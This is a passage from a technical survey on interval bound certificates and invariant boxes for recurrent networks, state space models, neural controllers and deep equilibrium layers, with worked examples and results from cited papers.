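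(a − 0.9)c + a(h − c) + (u − 1).

These terms are at most 0.02|c|, 0.92r and 0.05 in size, so the new state lies in a box with

c′ = 0.9c + 1 and r′ = 0.92r + 0.02|c| + 0.05.

Under repeated updates, the centre settles at 10, where c = 0.9c + 1. With the centre there, the radius follows r′ = 0.92r + 0.25 and settles at 0.25/0.08 = 3.125, which gives the box [6.875, 13.125]. From states in this box, the smallest possible new state is 0.88 × 6.875 + 0.95 = 7.0 and the largest is 0.92 × 13.125 + 1.05 = 13.125, so the box is invariant.

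In the long run, h approaches 0.95/0.12 = 7.92 if a and u stay at their lower limits, and 1.05/0.08 = 13.13 if they stay at their upper limits, so its true range is [7.92, 13.13]. The box's upper limit is exact, but its lower limit is about 1 too low because the radius rule uses the largest a on both sides. Applying interval rules to the lower and upper limits separately would give the exact range. Xie and Alanwar still use centres and radii because the centre then evolves independently of the radius, which gives simple formulas for long passages of text.

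An invariant box bounds the state only after the state has entered it. A network that starts at h = 0 is outside [6.88, 13.13], and with the lowest values of a and u it needs 16 steps to enter. The box [0, 13.13] is also invariant and contains the start, but it is more than twice as wide.

### A linear classifier with small row sums

When coordinates influence one another, the box radii stay bounded if every row of |A| sums to less than 1, where A is the matrix that multiplies the state. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applies this condition to a classifier with the linear update h′ = Ah + Bx. Let k be the largest row sum of |A| and b the largest row sum of |B|, and let every coordinate of x vary by up to δ. If all radii are at most r before an update, they are at most kr + δb after it. Radii that start at or below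 δb/(1 − k) therefore never exceed δb/(1 − k).

Thapliyal's classifier has eight state coordinates and labels online comments of up to 64 words as toxic or harmless. A training penalty on k reduced k from 1.091 to 0.999. At δ = 0.0001, the share of correctly classified comments that were certified rose from 41.0% to 59.2%. A typical typo moves a word vector by much more than this δ.

Two of the paper's theoretical claims are too strong. The rotating matrix is a counterexample to its claim that boxes are exact for every linear update. The paper also claims that boxes must diverge when k is 1 or more, but the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has k = 2.5 and its boxes still settle, because the spectral radius of |A| is 0.5. The results on length are unclear. In one experiment, the classifier without the penalty certifies nothing from 32 words on, but another experiment reports 42% at 64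 words. With k = 0.999, the limiting radius δb/(1 − k) is about 16 times the bound after 64 words, so the certified share at that length is weak evidence about much longer texts.

### A passage repeated forever

Xie and Alanwar consider K copies of the same passage followed by a film review. Each word vector in each copy can vary within its own box, independently of the other copies. They want a certificate that takes no more computation when K is larger.

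Running the centre and radius rules through one copy of the passage has the combined effect

c′ = pc + d and r′ = qr + β(c).

Here p is the product of the central values of a over the passage, q is the product of its upper limits, d is the centre that one copy produces from a centre of 0, and β(c) is the radius that one copy adds. In the one-coordinate example with a passage of one token, p = 0.9, d = 1, q = 0.92 and β(c) = 0.02|c| + 0.05. Since q is below 1, the boxes settle at

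c\* = d/(1 − p) and r\* = β(c\*)/(1 − q).

These settled boxes determine the next layer's input boxes, which also repeat with the passage, so the same formulas apply to each layer in turn. Ordinary IBP then runs over the review, starting from the settled box at the end of the passage. The final box of logits certifies the prediction for the infinite limit, meaning the logits the network approaches as K grows.

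The proof uses the fact that, for every finite K, the network's logits lie in the box that IBP computes for that K. As K grows, these boxes converge to the box for the infinite limit. The logits also converge, because the effect of distant text fades, so their limit must lie in that box.

This argument does not cover finite K. In an example from Xie and Alanwar, a = 0.5, u lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the classifier is correct when h is above 1.45 at the end of a one-token review. After infinitely many copies of a one-token passage, the starting state of 0 no longer affects h, which lies in [1.8, 2.2], and the certificate succeeds. After a single copy, the starting state still affects h, and u = 0.9 at both steps gives h = 1.35, so the classifier is wrong.

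The limit can also be far beyond what any real text would reach. A coordinate loses most of an old value over its time constant, which is about 1/(1 − a) tokens. Xie and Alanwar found a coordinate with a time constant of about 60 million tokens in one model that reads bytes.

### A box for every number of copies

Xie and Alanwar's wider certificate covers every K, including zero copies and the infinite limit. After k copies, the centre is (1 − pᵏ)c\*, which moves from 0 towards c\* without overshooting. The added radius β(c) is a convex function of c, so between 0 and c\* it is largest at one of the two ends. Let R be the larger of β(0)/(1 − q) and β(c\*)/(1 − q). If the radius is at most R before a copy, then afterwards it is at most

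qR + (1 − q)R = R.

The radius starts at 0, so it never exceeds R. A box that contains all the centres, widened by R on each side, therefore contains the state after any number of copies. In the first example, the centre lies between 1 and 10 after one or more copies and R is 3.125, so the box is [−2.13, 13.13]. This box also contains the starting state 0. The full construction similarly allows for the short convolution in each layer, which reads the last few inputs. These come from the previous copy if there is one and are otherwise empty.

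The wider box does not shrink to a point as the perturbation goes to zero, because it must still contain the different states the network reaches after different numbers of copies. The certificate can therefore succeed only if the unperturbed network is correct for every K. Slow coordinates make the box especially wide, since their limiting centre c\* can be very far from 0.

After ordinary training, that was enough to make the certificate for every K fail on almost every review. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the certificate for the infinite limit succeeded on 84 to 93.5% of reviews for the models with nonnegative diagonal transitions, but the certificate for every K succeeded on at most 0.5%. For the Mamba and minGRU models, the certificate for every K gave no finite bound on at least 87.5% of reviews, even with no perturbation.

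### How finite training texts hide slow coordinates

IBP training penalises wide boxes only on its training texts, which have finite length. In Mamba and the minGRU, slowing a coordinate down can reduce this penalty without narrowing the coordinate's long-run box.

To see how, take the minGRU update h′ = (1 − z)h + zg with a fixed z, and let g vary by 0.1 in either direction. After n tokens, the box for h has radius

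0.1(1 − (1 − z)ⁿ).

With z = 0.01, the radius after 512 tokens is 0.099. With z = 0.00001, it is 0.0005, about 200 times smaller. The long-run radius is still 0.1 in both cases, because z controls both how quickly the coordinate's old value decays and how much new input it takes in. A slow coordinate therefore accumulates almost no radius on the training texts and adds almost nothing to the penalty, but it still reaches its full radius on an unlimited context.

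Mamba has the same weakness because its timescale Δ controls both effects. The S4D variant that Xie and Alanwar tested does not have it, because its input term has no factor that shrinks when the coordinate slows down, but a common alternative method for computing the S4D coefficients would introduce one.

Their first training study fits this explanation. They trained each model with standard IBP against synonym changes, using reviews of at most 512 tokens, then certified 1,000 reviews. The table gives averages over three training runs.

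| Model | Review alone | Infinite limit | Every number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| minGRU | 52.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Real-valued S4D | 42.5% | 39.8% | 33.2% |

Mamba and the minGRU lost nearly all their certificates on unlimited contexts, while S4D kept most of them. In the more affected layer of each minGRU, between 42 and 70% of the coordinates had time constants above 4,096 tokens under perturbation. In the two S4D runs that had not collapsed, no coordinate had a time constant above 512 tokens. A counterfactual analysis also attributed most of the failures from wide boxes in Mamba and the minGRU to coordinates with time constants longer than the training texts, although two of its preset criteria each failed on one training run.

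### Training on the unlimited context

The remedy is to compute part of the penalty on the unlimited context itself. In a second study, Xie and Alanwar did this for half of the penalty examples in each batch, using the box that covers every number of copies. They also tried capping all time constants at 512 tokens. They trained these models on a gentler schedule than those in the first study.

The remedy worked for the minGRU. With the new penalty and the cap, the model classified 83.7% of reviews correctly, within 0.3 points of the same model without the remedy. The certificate for every number of copies succeeded on 72.2% of all reviews, only 2.8 points below the certified share for the review alone. The new penalty gave similar certificates without the cap.

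Mamba did less well. With the gentler schedule alone, it kept 78.5% of its certificates in the infinite limit, so the earlier collapse came partly from the training schedule. With the new penalty and the cap, it kept 99% for every number of copies, but its accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 points, and in two of the three runs accuracy was below 78%, the minimum that Xie and Alanwar had set in advance. Three runs are too few to estimate the change in accuracy well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 28.6 points to a gain of 8.8.

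For Mamba, a penalty based only on the box for the infinite limit reduced accuracy less, by an average of 2.2 points. For the minGRU, it reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. Both models kept at least 80% of their certificates in that limit, but these certificates do not cover any finite number of copies.

The construction also extends to contexts that do not repeat. If the box at every context position contains the vectors of several tokens, the certificate covers every text that uses only those tokens. With a single neutral token, it succeeded on 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for the minGRU after training with the new penalty and the cap. With sets of 8 or 64 tokens, it succeeded on none, because the box then covers far more than the actual texts.

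### Certified models that forget

The cap achieves some of this stability by making the network forget. With a time constant of 512 tokens, a coordinate keeps at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, of its old value after 4,096 tokens. Forgetting does no harm when the repeated passage comes before the review, because the network processes the review last. But it also makes the state change little after the first copy, so a certificate that covers every number of copies is close to a certificate for a single copy.

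When Xie and Alanwar put 4,096 neutral tokens after the review, however, the capped models retained no detectable evidence of the review in any of the three training runs. The minGRU without the cap or the new penalty still retained some in two of its three runs.

If text of unlimited length can follow a review, one box of logits per review cannot certify both positive and negative reviews at every length. Suppose one box certifies a positive review and another certifies a negative one. Each box guarantees a fixed minimum lead for its own label. But old information fades in these layers, so if the same text follows both reviews, their logits become arbitrarily close as that text grows. At some length, the two leads can no longer both hold. The same argument rules out zonotopes and other bounded sets, if one set has to certify all lengths at once.

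A certificate can still cover later text up to a fixed length. On a separate task that required memory, Xie and Alanwar capped this length at 2,048 tokens, twice the span the network had to remember. Only this setting kept certificates for every number of earlier copies while staying within five points of the memory performance of ordinary IBP training, and it did so in all three runs of both models.

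### Limits that grow with time

In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) use bounds that widen at each step to verify ReLU networks in which every neuron can affect every other. For each neuron, they look for two slopes, α and γ, such that the value it stores before step t always lies between α(t − 1) and γ(t − 1).

The running example is a neuron that starts at 0 and follows h′ = ReLU(h + x), with x between −3 and 3. The proposed upper limit on its value before step t is 3(t − 1). This holds at the start because both sides are 0. If it holds before step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before the next step. To prove an output property, the verifier treats the stored value and the time t as extra inputs to one copy of the network. It can then rule out an output of 16 in the first five steps, because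 the value can reach at most 15.

With one neuron, the program finds a suitable slope by binary search. With several neurons that affect each other, tightening one limit can invalidate another, so an optimiser chooses all the slopes together. A verifier for feedforward networks then checks the resulting limits. If they hold but are too loose to prove the property, the program tightens them.

Jacoby and colleagues tested six small speaker-recognition networks, each with up to eight recurrent neurons per layer. They repeated a fixed input for 2 to 20 steps and allowed every coordinate to change by 0.01 at each step. The program proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties, or 67%, with a median time of 5.39 seconds. Each property ruled out a switch only to the original runner-up speaker.

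On a smaller network, the program proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a verifier based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. However, each proof holds only up to a preset number of steps, and the program proved fewer properties as that number grew. The linear limits keep widening even when the neuron's actual values level off, because the limits have no constant term to represent a fixed ceiling.

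### Systems with a neural controller

Recurrent updates also arise when a neural network controls a physical system, such as a vehicle. The network takes the current position and speed as input and outputs the steering and acceleration, which determine the next state. The state usually changes in continuous time, and a box is then invariant if the state's velocity never points out of the box on any face. Xie and Alanwar note that other researchers have used interval methods to certify invariance for systems with neural controllers.

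When no small invariant box is available, a verifier can split the initial box into smaller ones and follow each separately. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, decide where and when to split by estimating how fast each box grows. They prove that the distance from a true trajectory to the limits of its box is at most eᶜᵗ times its initial value, plus terms for outside disturbances and for errors in the bounds on the controller. Here t is time and c is a matrix measure, which bounds the growth rate of a linear system in a chosen norm. Unlike a norm, c can be negative, in which case the effect of the initial uncertainty shrinks toward zero over time.

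Before each new control decision, the algorithm follows a box for a short part of the coming interval and predicts its width at the end of the interval. If the predicted width is above a preset limit, the algorithm goes back and halves the box in every coordinate, which produces 16 boxes for a vehicle with four state variables. The algorithm can reuse the bounds on the network's output for the smaller boxes, and these bounds usually take the most computation.

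On a simple linear benchmark, Harapanahalli and colleagues report 33% better accuracy than earlier partitioning methods in a quarter of the time. In one comparison on a nonlinear vehicle model, splitting adaptively instead of splitting everything at the start reduced the volume of the final box from 1.99 to 1.69 and the running time from 1.85 to 1.58 seconds. The vehicle test covered only five control decisions.

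## When the box equation of an equilibrium layer has one solution

When a recurrent network reads a passage that repeats forever, the settled boxes describe a limit that no finite text reaches. An equilibrium layer outputs its limit, so its verifier needs the settled box. Xie and Alanwar note this difference between interval fixed points over time and over depth. The settled box must solve its own equation, which can have several solutions, or none that describes a box, even when the layer has exactly one output for every input. Neither problem occurs when the spectral radius of |W| is below 1.

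### Two coupled equations

The layer returns the solution of z = σ(Wz + Ux + b). If x has centre x₀ and each coordinate can vary by ε, then Ux + b lies between

p = Ux₀ + b − |U|e and q = Ux₀ + b + |U|e,

where e again has ε in every place. Let ℓ and u be the lower and upper limits for z. A positive weight passes upper limits on to upper limits, while a negative weight turns a lower limit into an upper one. So split W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones, with 0 everywhere else. The box version of the layer is then

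ℓ = σ(W⁺ℓ + W⁻u + p)

u = σ(W⁺u + W⁻ℓ + q).

This is the box rule from the first section with the same box on both sides. The two equations depend on each other if W has a negative entry.

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, use a small classifier as their running example:

z₁ = ReLU(0.5z₁ − 0.1z₂ + 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

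z₂ = ReLU(0.1z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂).

At x = (0.2, 0.5) the equilibrium is about (0.123, 0.085), and the classifier chooses class 1 because z₁ is larger than z₂. With ε = 0.05, the terms in x lie in [0.06, 0.08] for the first neuron and [0.02, 0.04] for the second. The equations for the first neuron's limits are

ℓ₁ = ReLU(0.5ℓ₁ − 0.1u₂ + 0.06) and u₁ = ReLU(0.5u₁ − 0.1ℓ₂ + 0.08).

Together with the equations for the second neuron, they have one solution, which puts z₁ in [0.098, 0.148] and z₂ in [0.060, 0.110].

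To see what governs such a system, stack ℓ and u into one long vector. Apart from the activation and the constants, the update multiplies this vector by

C = the matrix with block rows (W⁺, W⁻) and (W⁻, W⁺).

If both halves of the stacked vector equal v, then C maps both to Wv, because W⁺ + W⁻ = W. If the halves are −v and v, C maps them to −|W|v and |W|v, because W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. Every stacked vector is the sum of one vector of each kind, with the box's centre as v in the first and its radius as v in the second. The eigenvalues of C are therefore those of W together with those of |W|. The spectral radius of |W| is at least that of W, so it is also the spectral radius of C.

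### Why there is exactly one box

For a linear layer, the eigenvalues of C would determine whether the box equation has one solution. But ReLU can switch neurons off and turn a shrinking update into a growing one, as an example in the first section showed, so the proof has to use absolute values.

Suppose we apply the box update to any two candidate pairs of limits. For each neuron i, let δᵢ be the larger of the difference between their lower limits and the difference between their upper limits before the update. Each weight multiplies a difference by at most its absolute value, and the activation never increases it, so the differences are at most |W|δ after one update and |W|ᵏδ after k updates. If the spectral radius of |W| is below 1, |W|ᵏ shrinks to zero as k grows. The update leaves solutions of the box equations unchanged, so any two solutions must then be identical.

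The same inequality shows that a solution exists, once distances have suitable weights. Let **1** be the vector of ones and let

v = **1** + |W|**1** + |W|²**1** + …,

which is finite because the powers die out. Then |W|v = v − **1**, so every entry of |W|v is smaller than the matching entry of v by at least a fixed factor. Measure the distance between two boxes by the largest δᵢ/vᵢ. In this measure the box update is a contraction, and by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point, which plain repetition reaches from any start. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove this with a different choice of weights, an eigenvector of |W|, which makes the contraction factor equal to the spectral radius of |W|. In the two-neuron example that factor is 0.6.

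A program has to stop after finitely many updates. A lemma in *Implicit Graph Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the remaining error for ordinary equilibria, and the argument carries over to boxes. After k updates, the limits are within

|W|ᵏ(I − |W|)⁻¹δ

of their final values, where δ now holds the changes made by the first update.

### Why the box contains every equilibrium

The solution of the box equations is useful only if it contains the layer's output for every allowed x. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, and Davydov and colleagues prove this by induction. Fix one allowed x and start the ordinary update and both limits at 0, so that ℓ ≤ z ≤ u holds at the start. Suppose it holds after k updates. Multiplying by W⁺ preserves the order and multiplying by W⁻ reverses it, so

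W⁺ℓ + W⁻u ≤ Wz ≤ W⁺u + W⁻ℓ.

Because σ is increasing, adding p ≤ Ux + b ≤ q and then applying σ gives the same order after k + 1 updates. All three sequences converge when the spectral radius of |W| is below 1, and their limits have the same order.

The induction shows only that each box contains the state after the same number of updates, so a box computed before the iteration converges may not contain the equilibrium. In the two-neuron example, the first update from 0 gives the intervals [0.06, 0.08] and [0.02, 0.04], and neither contains the corresponding coordinate of the equilibrium.

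Starting from a large box avoids the problem. If the box update maps the starting box into itself, each new box lies inside the last one, and all of them are valid. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map of a box into itself has a fixed point there. For each allowed x, the ordinary update maps each of these boxes into itself, so each contains an equilibrium. If the layer has only one equilibrium for that x, every box contains it. In the example, the box update maps the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] to [0, 0.58] × [0.02, 0.64]. A program that starts from this square can stop at any time and still have valid bounds, apart from rounding.

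Brouwer's theorem also shows that the enclosure holds without the condition on |W|. If the layer has only one equilibrium per input, any solution of the box equations with ℓ ≤ u contains every true equilibrium.

A unique, valid box can still be too large to certify a prediction. The box for the two neurons allows z₁ − z₂ to range from −0.012 to 0.088, so it doesn't certify class 1. The true range is 0.015 to 0.062, and Müller and colleagues certify the prediction using sets that record relations between the neurons.

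### The monotone condition

Winston and Kolter's monDEQ guarantees one equilibrium per input without restricting |W|. Winston and Kolter require a number m above 0 such that, for every vector v,

v · Wv ≤ (1 − m)|v|².

Equivalently, no eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, exceeds 1 − m. The condition limits how large a component W can produce in the direction of the vector it multiplies, but not the size of components perpendicular or opposite to that vector.

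Many layers meet this condition at the start of training, but the weights normally drift out of it later. Winston and Kolter therefore build it into the weights by writing

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where training can choose the matrices A and B freely. The term AᵀA contributes −|Av|² to v · Wv, which is never positive, and B − Bᵀ contributes nothing. Conversely, every W that meets the condition has this form, so the parameterization excludes no permitted layer.

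A short argument shows that two equilibria for the same x must coincide. Let d be their difference. The inputs to σ then differ by Wd. The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, so in each coordinate dᵢ is either zero or has the same sign as (Wd)ᵢ and is no larger in size. Hence dᵢ² ≤ dᵢ(Wd)ᵢ, and summing over the coordinates gives

|d|² ≤ d · Wd ≤ (1 − m)|d|².

Since m is positive, d must be zero.

Because plain repetition can cycle, Winston and Kolter's simplest solver for ReLU layers moves only part of the way at each step:

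z′ = ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

Let L be the largest factor by which I − W lengthens any vector. Before the ReLU, a step multiplies the squared distance between two points by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L², which is below 1 when α is between 0 and 2m/L². The solver is then a contraction, and its fixed point is the equilibrium. A second solver, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, works for every positive α and usually needs fewer steps, but each step multiplies by the inverse of I + α(I − W).

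None of this applies to the box equations. They describe an equilibrium layer with the matrix C, and the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of C are those of the symmetric parts of W and |W| together. The monotone condition on W constrains only the half that come from W. Imposing the condition on |W| as well restores uniqueness, but it forces the spectral radius of |W| to be at most 1 − m, so it admits no layer that the spectral-radius condition excludes.

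### One output, three solutions

A single neuron shows how the box equations go wrong. Consider

z = ReLU(−2z + x), with x between 1 and 1.3.

The monotone condition holds with m = 3. The output is x/3, so its true range is about [0.33, 0.43]. The box equations are

ℓ = ReLU(−2u + 1) and u = ReLU(−2ℓ + 1.3),

and they have three solutions.

| Lower limit ℓ | Upper limit u | Is it a box? |
|---|---|---|
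| 0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.533 | 0.233 | No, the limits are in the wrong order |
| 1 | 0 | No, the limits are in the wrong order |

Repeated updates from ℓ = u = 0 reach none of them. The first update gives ℓ = 1 and u = 1.3, the second returns both to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Moving ℓ and u only a third of the way to their updated values at each step stops the cycle, but they then approach 0 and 1.3. This box contains the true range, as Brouwer's theorem guarantees, but is 13 times as wide.

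A smaller perturbation hardly tightens the bounds. If x lies between 1 and 1 + δ, the only ordered solution is [0, 1 + δ] for every positive δ. The interval rule treats the z on the right of the equation as independent of the z on the left, so it ignores that a higher output lowers itself. As a result, the stabilising weight −2 doubles the interval's width.

### One output, no box

A monotone layer with several neurons may have no valid box. For example, let z = ReLU(Wz + x) have three neurons, where W is a positive number a times the matrix with rows (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and let each coordinate of x lie within ε of 1. Then v · Wv = 0 for every v, so the monotone condition holds with m = 1 for any a. The equilibrium at x = (1, 1, 1) is also (1, 1, 1). Repeating the uniqueness argument with two different inputs shows that every coordinate of the equilibrium stays within 1.74ε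 of 1.

The boxes are the same in all three coordinates. The table assumes that ε is positive and below 0.5.

| a | Spectral radius of \|W\| | Box for each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε] |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | [0, 4 + 4ε] |
| 1.5 | 3 | None |

At a = 0.75, the lower limits fall to 0, where ReLU stops them, and the upper limits then settle near 4. At a = 1.5, the lower limits also fall to 0, but the upper limits then follow u′ = 1.5u + 1 + ε and grow without bound. Any box that solved the equations would have to contain every box in this sequence, so no solution exists.

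These examples reflect a general limit. Suppose all lower limits in a ReLU layer are positive. ReLU then changes nothing, and the box radii satisfy

r = |W|r + |U|e.

If every entry of |U|e is positive, this equation has a nonnegative solution only when the spectral radius of |W| is below 1. If the spectral radius is 1 or more, any valid box must have a lower limit of 0 for at least one neuron. Such a box cannot shrink to an equilibrium in which every neuron is active, however small ε becomes. A finite box can still exist in this case, but it can be useless near ordinary equilibria.

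### Constraining |W| directly

The condition on |W| predates interval certificates for equilibrium layers. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues used it in *Implicit Deep Learning* (2019) to guarantee that z = σ(Wz + Ux + b) has exactly one solution and that simply repeating the update converges to it. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) applies the same condition to neural controllers, so that each measurement produces exactly one control action.

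The spectral radius is hard to constrain during training because the permitted matrices do not form a convex set. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0) both have spectral radius 0, but their average has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and spectral radius 2. El Ghaoui and colleagues therefore require every row of |W| to sum to less than 1. This condition is convex and implies a spectral radius below 1, and a program can enforce it by moving the weights to the nearest permitted matrix after each training step.

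For ReLU layers, the stricter row-sum rule excludes no function that the spectral-radius rule allows. ReLU(sv) equals s·ReLU(v) for any positive s, so one can rescale a neuron's value and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's output. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a largest row sum of 2.5. Storing an eighth of the first neuron's value turns the 2 into 0.25, which lowers the largest row sum to 0.75. El Ghaoui and colleagues show that a suitable rescaling always brings the row sums of |W| below 1 if its spectral radius is below 1. This doesn't work for tanh, because tanh(sv) generally doesn't equal s·tanh(v).

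Deep feedforward networks also satisfy the condition on |W|. Any feedforward network can be written as an equilibrium layer in which z lists the neurons of all its layers and W connects each layer only to the next. A signal then leaves the network after finitely many steps, so some power of |W| is zero and the spectral radius of |W| is 0, however large the weights are. Davydov and colleagues prove that for this W, the box equations return exactly the box that IBP computes layer by layer. That box can be very large for a deep network, so a spectral radius of 0 guarantees a single finite box but not a tight one.

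### IBP-MonDEQ and CerDEQ

Two papers from 2022 turned the box equations into layers for certified training. Wei and Kolter (2022) introduced IBP-MonDEQ in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*. Its bounds are the fixed point of an equilibrium equation modelled on IBP, and the layer's parameterization ensures that the equation has exactly one fixed point. They interpret the result as IBP on an infinitely deep network with the same weights in every layer.

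Davydov and colleagues argue that the conditions for convergence in IBP-MonDEQ are strong and limit what the layer can express. Gao and colleagues say that interval certificates for equilibrium models are usually loose.

CerDEQ, the design by Li and colleagues, solves for ℓ and u with the layer with matrix C, which they call an adjoint DEQ. They require C to shorten every vector, which means that its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens a vector, must be below 1. They prove that this norm is the larger of the spectral norms of W and |W|. The norm of |W| is never smaller than that of W, so in effect they require the norm of |W| to be below 1. This is stricter than the condition on the spectral radius. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) fails it before a change of units.

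The obvious way to meet the requirement is to divide W by the norm of |W|. When Li and colleagues tried this kind of scaling, some of the weight matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions) fell during training to less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. The layer then behaved as if it had fewer channels.

The constraint may encourage this collapse. A 100 × 100 matrix W with every entry equal to 0.01 has |W| = W and norm 1, but it passes on only the average of its inputs. A matrix with mixed signs that spreads its effect over all directions must have a much smaller norm to satisfy the same constraint.

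Li and colleagues counter the loss with two steps:

1. After each training step, they replace W with an approximation of the nearest matrix O whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. They use five rounds of Björck's method, a repeated formula that pulls all singular values towards 1. A singular value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.79, then 0.98, then almost exactly 1.
2. They divide O by √n, where n is the number of its columns. The norm of |O| is at most √m, where m is the number of rows and m ≤ n, because a matrix's norm never exceeds the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

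After the division, the norm of |W| is at most 1. It can equal 1, as when O is a square matrix whose entries are all ±1/√n. Learned scaling factors strictly between 0 and 1, one for each channel, then bring the norm below 1. For a convolution, n is the number of input channels times the kernel size. The bound of 1 then follows most directly from the row sums, because the n weights in each row have a Euclidean norm of 1/√n, so their absolute values sum to at most 1.

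Since the adjoint layer has exactly one fixed point, Li and colleagues can find it with Anderson's method instead of repeated box updates. They also choose the initial spread of the weights in U so that, on average, the output box starts no wider than the input box. Their calculation assumes that ReLU halves an interval's width on average. If D is the average width that the input adds, the average output width w satisfies w ≤ (w + D)/2, so w is at most D. They set the spread so that D equals the input width.

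### What the constraints exclude

Dividing by √n leaves little feedback in the layer. If O is a square orthogonal matrix with 100 rows, Wz is at most a tenth as long as z. The equilibrium σ(Wz + Ux + b) therefore differs from σ(Ux + b), the output of one ordinary layer, by at most a tenth of the equilibrium's length. For a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels, the limit is an eighth. After this scaling, most of the result comes from the first pass, although Li and colleagues attribute much of the appeal of equilibrium layers to their infinite depth. They get additional depth in their model for small colour photographs by stacking three equilibrium layers, and they acknowledge that orthogonal weights only partly offset the harm from the strict constraint.

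A less cautious scaling factor would not change much. CerDEQ multiplies an orthogonal matrix with 100 rows by 0.1. For a typical random orthogonal matrix of that size, even the weakest condition on |W| allows a factor of only about 0.125, as found earlier for recurrent networks, while the monotone condition allows any factor below 1. Most of the restriction therefore comes from requiring the box equations to have one solution. A layer can keep stronger feedback under the |W| condition only if its weights have a more favourable pattern, such as the one-way connections of a feedforward network or feedback loops with few mixed signs.

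The |W| condition also excludes some layers that have exactly one equilibrium for every input. El Ghaoui and colleagues point out that a ReLU layer with a triangular W has this property exactly when each neuron's weight on itself is below 1. That weight can be −2 or −200, since strong negative feedback only steadies the neuron, but the spectral radius of |W| is then at least 2 or 200. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) gives a less restrictive condition that keeps the sign of each neuron's weight on itself, and it admits the neuron z = ReLU(−2z + x).

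## Tighter equilibrium boxes from exact self-connections

The plain box equations give poor bounds for the neuron z = ReLU(−2z + x) because they treat the z on the right as independent of the z on the left. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) keeps the box but corrects this error for every neuron's weight on itself by changing which limits the negative self-weights multiply.

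### Which limit each weight multiplies

Split W into two parts. M holds every neuron's weight on itself, whatever its sign, and all positive weights between different neurons. N holds the negative weights between different neurons. With p and q as the lower and upper limits of Ux + b, the new equations are

ℓ = σ(Mℓ + Nu + p)

u = σ(Mu + Nℓ + q).

Jafarpour and colleagues call this the embedded network, and the approach is known as a mixed monotone embedding. It differs from the plain box equations only where a neuron has a negative weight on itself. That weight now multiplies the neuron's own limit instead of the opposite one. For z = ReLU(−2z + x) with x between 1 and 1.3, the equations become ℓ = ReLU(−2ℓ + 1) and u = ReLU(−2u + 1.3), and their solution, [0.33, 0.43], is the exact range of z.

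To see why this is valid, suppose z moves continuously with velocity −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b), which is zero exactly at the layer's equilibria. To leave a box, z has to cross one of its faces. On the face where zᵢ = ℓᵢ, neuron i's value is known exactly, while the other neurons can be anywhere within their limits. The worst case therefore multiplies neuron i's weight on itself by ℓᵢ, and the weight from each other neuron by that neuron's less favourable limit.

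This reasoning holds for equilibria but not for recurrent networks. For the first section's update, h′ = ReLU(x − 0.5h), the embedding gives the exact range of the equilibrium layer. A recurrent network's state can leave that range because its old and new values can differ.

Davydov and colleagues prove that the embedding's box is never larger than the plain one when the spectral radius of |W| is below 1. Applying the plain update to the embedding's box can only widen it, because the update swaps a neuron's own limit for the opposite one. Repeated plain updates therefore expand the box until it reaches the plain solution, which must contain the embedding's box.

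### The matrix measure

The condition for a single solution uses a positive weight ηᵢ for each neuron, which sets the unit for changes in that neuron's value. The size of a change in z is then the largest |Δzᵢ|/ηᵢ. In this norm, the matrix measure of W is

μ(W) = the largest value, over all neurons i, of Wᵢᵢ + the sum of (ηⱼ/ηᵢ)|Wᵢⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

The ordinary matrix norm uses |Wᵢᵢ| where the measure uses Wᵢᵢ. Making a negative self-weight more negative therefore raises the norm but can lower the measure. For the single neuron with weight −2, the norm is 2 and the measure is −2.

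The choice of η matters when neurons affect one another unequally. Jafarpour and colleagues give an example in which W has rows (−0.25, −0.25) and (0.75, −0.25). With equal weights, the two rows give 0 and 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. Making η₂ about 1.73 times η₁ makes the two values equal and lowers the measure to 0.18.

Suppose μ(W) is below 1 for some choice of η. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the layer then has exactly one equilibrium for every input, and that the embedding equations have exactly one solution. This solution is a box that contains the equilibrium for every allowed input. To find it, a program moves both limits a fraction α of the way towards their updated values:

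ℓ′ = (1 − α)ℓ + ασ(Mℓ + Nu + p)

u′ = (1 − α)u + ασ(Mu + Nℓ + q).

The fraction α can be anything above 0 and up to 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the most negative self-weight, or 0 if there is none. Each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most

1 − α(1 − μ⁺),

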